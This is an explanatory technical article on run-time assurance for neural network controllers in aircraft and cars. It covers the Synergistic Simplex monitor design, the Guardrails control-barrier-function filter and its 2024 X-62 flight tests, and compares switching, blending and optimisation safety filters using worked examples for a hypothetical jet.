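Collins Aerospace and its partners applied the same arrangement to a neural network that taxis an aircraft. The company's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) puts the network in place of the complex function in the 2017 standard. The network may still behave in unexpected ways, but the monitors and the switch should keep that from affecting safety.

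*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) describes the team's demonstration. According to the project's page on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and a simulated defect in the learned component. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

Unlike the F-16 record, the demonstration involved a learned controller. But the team had chosen the defect, so the result is weak evidence about defects nobody expects. Taxiing is also an easier case, because an aircraft on the ground can usually brake to a stop. In the air, the recovery function has to keep the aircraft flying until a person or another system can take over.

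### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

Simple monitors are often overcautious because they have less information than the network. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) address this problem for self-driving cars in *Synergistic Simplex*. Their earlier design, Perception Simplex, uses a laser scanner and a geometric method to detect obstacles that the network has missed. The method always detects an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The car can therefore always stop in time if it stays below a certain speed. But the monitor cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may brake for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

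The network does estimate the lanes, but safety standards normally keep such unverified outputs out of a monitor. Synergistic Simplex allows some of them, depending on how they relate to the learned function under supervision, here the obstacle detector:

- **Independent outputs are allowed.** Lane detection qualifies if neither it nor the obstacle detector depends on the other.
- **Upstream outputs are prohibited.** If an output feeds the obstacle detector, one fault could mislead both the detector and the monitor.
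- **Downstream outputs are excluded.** They depend on the obstacle detector, and sending them to the monitor would create a loop that the proof does not cover.

To apply the upstream rule to the example jet, suppose the learned autopilot gets the jet's weight from a second network, which estimates 45,000 kilograms when the true figure is 60,000. At 190 knots, the autopilot would treat 2.39 g as available when the wing can produce only 1.79 g. A monitor that used the same estimate would approve a command for 2.39 g.

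Synergistic Simplex also lets the monitor send information back to the network. If the network proposes an unsafe action, the monitor first returns the limit that action would break and requests another proposal. It overrides the network only if the second proposal is unsafe too.

Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane information in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design and obstacle position. The obstacle was stationary, and they made the network miss it in every run.

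| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

They tested the second-proposal mechanism separately, with a different simulator and planner, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes instead of making an emergency stop. They have not yet run both mechanisms together.

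The safety guarantee depends on working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane detection. If the network gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, the new monitor may ignore an obstacle that the old one would have braked for. Bansal and colleagues calculate that if each fault has an even chance of passing to the next component, the chance of unsafe behaviour is 50 per cent with the old monitor, 62.5 per cent with the new one and 75 per cent with none.

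The paper doesn't examine the independence condition closely enough. The lane and obstacle estimates come from a single end-to-end network that uses the same camera and laser data for both. A fault in any processing they share would be upstream of both estimates, which the rules prohibit. An aviation team would need to show that the two functions are separate inside the network as well as in the diagram.

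### How Guardrails blends two commands

Switching replaces the whole command at once. The Guardrails method of Singletary and colleagues mixes it gradually with a safe one. It builds on control barrier functions, which are margin functions whose positive region is an invariant set. The ordinary altitude margin fails this test, as the 20-degree dive shows. Guardrails calculates a better margin during flight by repeating these steps:

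1. Simulate the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state. In the flight tests, this was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude.
2. Calculate the margin to every limit throughout the simulated manoeuvre, and check that the manoeuvre ends in a safe state.
3. Take the smallest of these margins as h.
4. Calculate the weight of the backup command, λ = exp(−βh), treating a negative h as zero. The constant β sets how close to the limit the filter begins to act.
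5. Send the aircraft the command (1 − λ) × requested + λ × backup.

If h is zero, λ is 1 and the aircraft flies the backup manoeuvre, which the simulation has just shown to stay inside the limits. The guarantee follows from this, provided the simulation is accurate.

Suppose the example jet uses the 2.5 g pull-up as its backup manoeuvre and β is 0.005 per foot. The jet is in the 20-degree dive at 300 knots, and the learned autopilot requests 0.5 g, which would steepen the dive.

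| Height above floor | Smallest margin, h | λ | Command sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,314 feet | 1,000 feet | 0.007 | 0.51 g |
| 514 feet | 200 feet | 0.37 | 1.24 g |
| 314 feet | 0 | 1 | 2.5 g |

At 1,314 feet, the autopilot has almost full control. At 514 feet, the blended command is already enough to start making the dive shallower.

The simulation has to cover the whole manoeuvre. At 300 knots and 60 degrees of bank, the example jet would take about 29 seconds to turn 180 degrees, so the computer would have to simulate 29 seconds of flight each time it updated the command. Guardrails uses a simplified flight model partly to make this practical.

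### The 2024 flight tests

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62 with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in September 2024. They completed 14 test points in five flights, and a human pilot tried to break the limits. They believe these flights were the first use of a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. They had previously used the method on a small quadrotor, which stopped from over 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a virtual wall.

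The load factor limits were 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard and requested much more than 4 g, but the filter never commanded more than 4 g. The small overshoots mentioned earlier occurred because the aircraft's response is more complicated than the simple lag in the model.

**Altitude.** The floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling 22,700. The aircraft started just under 21,000 feet, and the pilot tried to push it through the ceiling and then the floor, but it stayed between them. The pilot always kept some control because λ never reached 1, and λ fell quickly when the pilot turned away from a limit. While the pilot pushed against the floor, however, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control shifted between pilot and filter. The filter also began to act quite far above the floor.

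In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at a boundary on the map, and the filter turned the aircraft parallel to it. The pilot tried to roll towards the boundary for about 25 seconds, but the filter prevented it. In later tests with several limits at once, the filter banked the aircraft to about 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle requires 3.9 g, just within the 4 g limit. The example jet could not hold altitude when banked beyond about 66 degrees without exceeding 2.5 g, so it would need more room to turn at the same speed.

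One of the final tests ran for ten minutes and combined the boundary, the floor and the load limits. The pilot repeatedly tried to violate them. The aircraft stayed above the floor and did not cross the boundary, but it again exceeded the load limits by small amounts.

### What the flights leave open

The controller in the Guardrails flights was a person, although the X-62 can also fly under AI control. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the aircraft has since guided itself into position against another aircraft. A pilot who tries to break a limit is a demanding test, but a network could fail differently, for example by reversing its command many times a second. The proof also requires the requested command to vary continuously with the aircraft's state, so a network that switches between fixed options, as ACAS Xu does, would not qualify.

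The fourteen successes show that the method works on a real aircraft, but they are also too few to establish a low failure rate in service. Even if they had been independent random trials, they would rule out only failure rates above 28 per cent at 99 per cent confidence.

The flight model set the angle of attack to zero, so it could not represent a stall. It also did not predict changes in airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. A similar loss of speed could make the backup manoeuvre impossible for the example jet. The jet can pull 2.5 g at 240 knots, but if a hard turn slows it to 210 knots, the wing can produce only 2.19 g. The simulation would still show a safe 2.5 g pull-up, and the calculated invariant set would include states from which the jet cannot recover. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch.

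The load-factor test applies more narrowly than the others because it clamped the command instead of blending. If the example jet overshot by 0.2 g, engineers would have to cap its commands at 2.3 g unless they used a better model of how the aircraft responds.

### Switching, blending and optimising

Many other filters look for the safe command closest to the requested one. When they use a control barrier function, they usually let the margin h shrink no faster than a rate proportional to its size:

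dh/dt ≥ −αh

The margin can then approach zero but not cross it. With α at 0.5 per second, a margin of 200 feet may shrink by at most 100 feet per second. In the example dive, h is again the smallest margin along the pull-up, and at load factor n it shrinks by

173 × (2.5 − n) / (2.5 − cos 20°) feet per second

so the filter must command at least 1.60 g when h is 200 feet. If the autopilot requests more than that, the filter leaves the command alone.

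The next table compares the three methods on this dive, assuming the jet responds instantly. The exact figures depend on α and β, but the differences in behaviour do not.

| Smallest margin | Requested | Switching | Blending | Optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 feet | 0.5 g | 0.5 g | 0.51 g | 0.5 g |
| 200 feet | 0.5 g | 0.5 g | 1.24 g | 1.60 g |
| 200 feet | 2.0 g | 2.0 g | 2.18 g | 2.0 g |
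| 0 | 0.5 g | 2.5 g | 2.5 g | 2.5 g |

Switching is the simplest of the three methods to verify and the only one with a long service record, on the F-16. Singletary and colleagues call it disruptive. That criticism is fair if an aircraft has to fly along a limit for minutes, because control would keep switching back and forth. The disruption matters much less for a last-second pull-up that most pilots will never experience.

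Blending avoids the sudden change and lets the aircraft stay near a limit, as the flights showed, but it also alters commands that were already safe, like the 2.0 g request in the table. A larger β would reduce this interference, but the filter would act later and more abruptly. Fixing the gentle bobbing near the floor requires the opposite, taking more control from the pilot. Singletary and colleagues accepted the bobbing because they wanted the pilot to keep some authority, a reason that largely doesn't apply when the supervised controller is a network.

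Optimisation changes commands least, but it requires calculating how h varies with the aircraft's state. When h comes from a simulated manoeuvre, the computer must also track how a small change in each starting quantity affects the rest of the flight. With eight quantities, that adds 64 equations to the original eight. Guardrails avoids this work. For a simple margin with a known formula, such as the one in this dive, the extra work is small, so optimisation is probably the better choice.

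Nobody has compared all three on the same aircraft, and a design can combine them. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) describes an aircraft in which a filter changes the network's commands to the closest ones that avoid collisions and respect a geofence. A separate monitor gives control to a human safety pilot if the aircraft breaks its envelope limits, and the pilot can also take over at any time. The pilot needs time to react, though. In the example dive, the jet would lose 520 feet during a three-second delay, so the pilot would need about 830 feet above the floor to recover in time.
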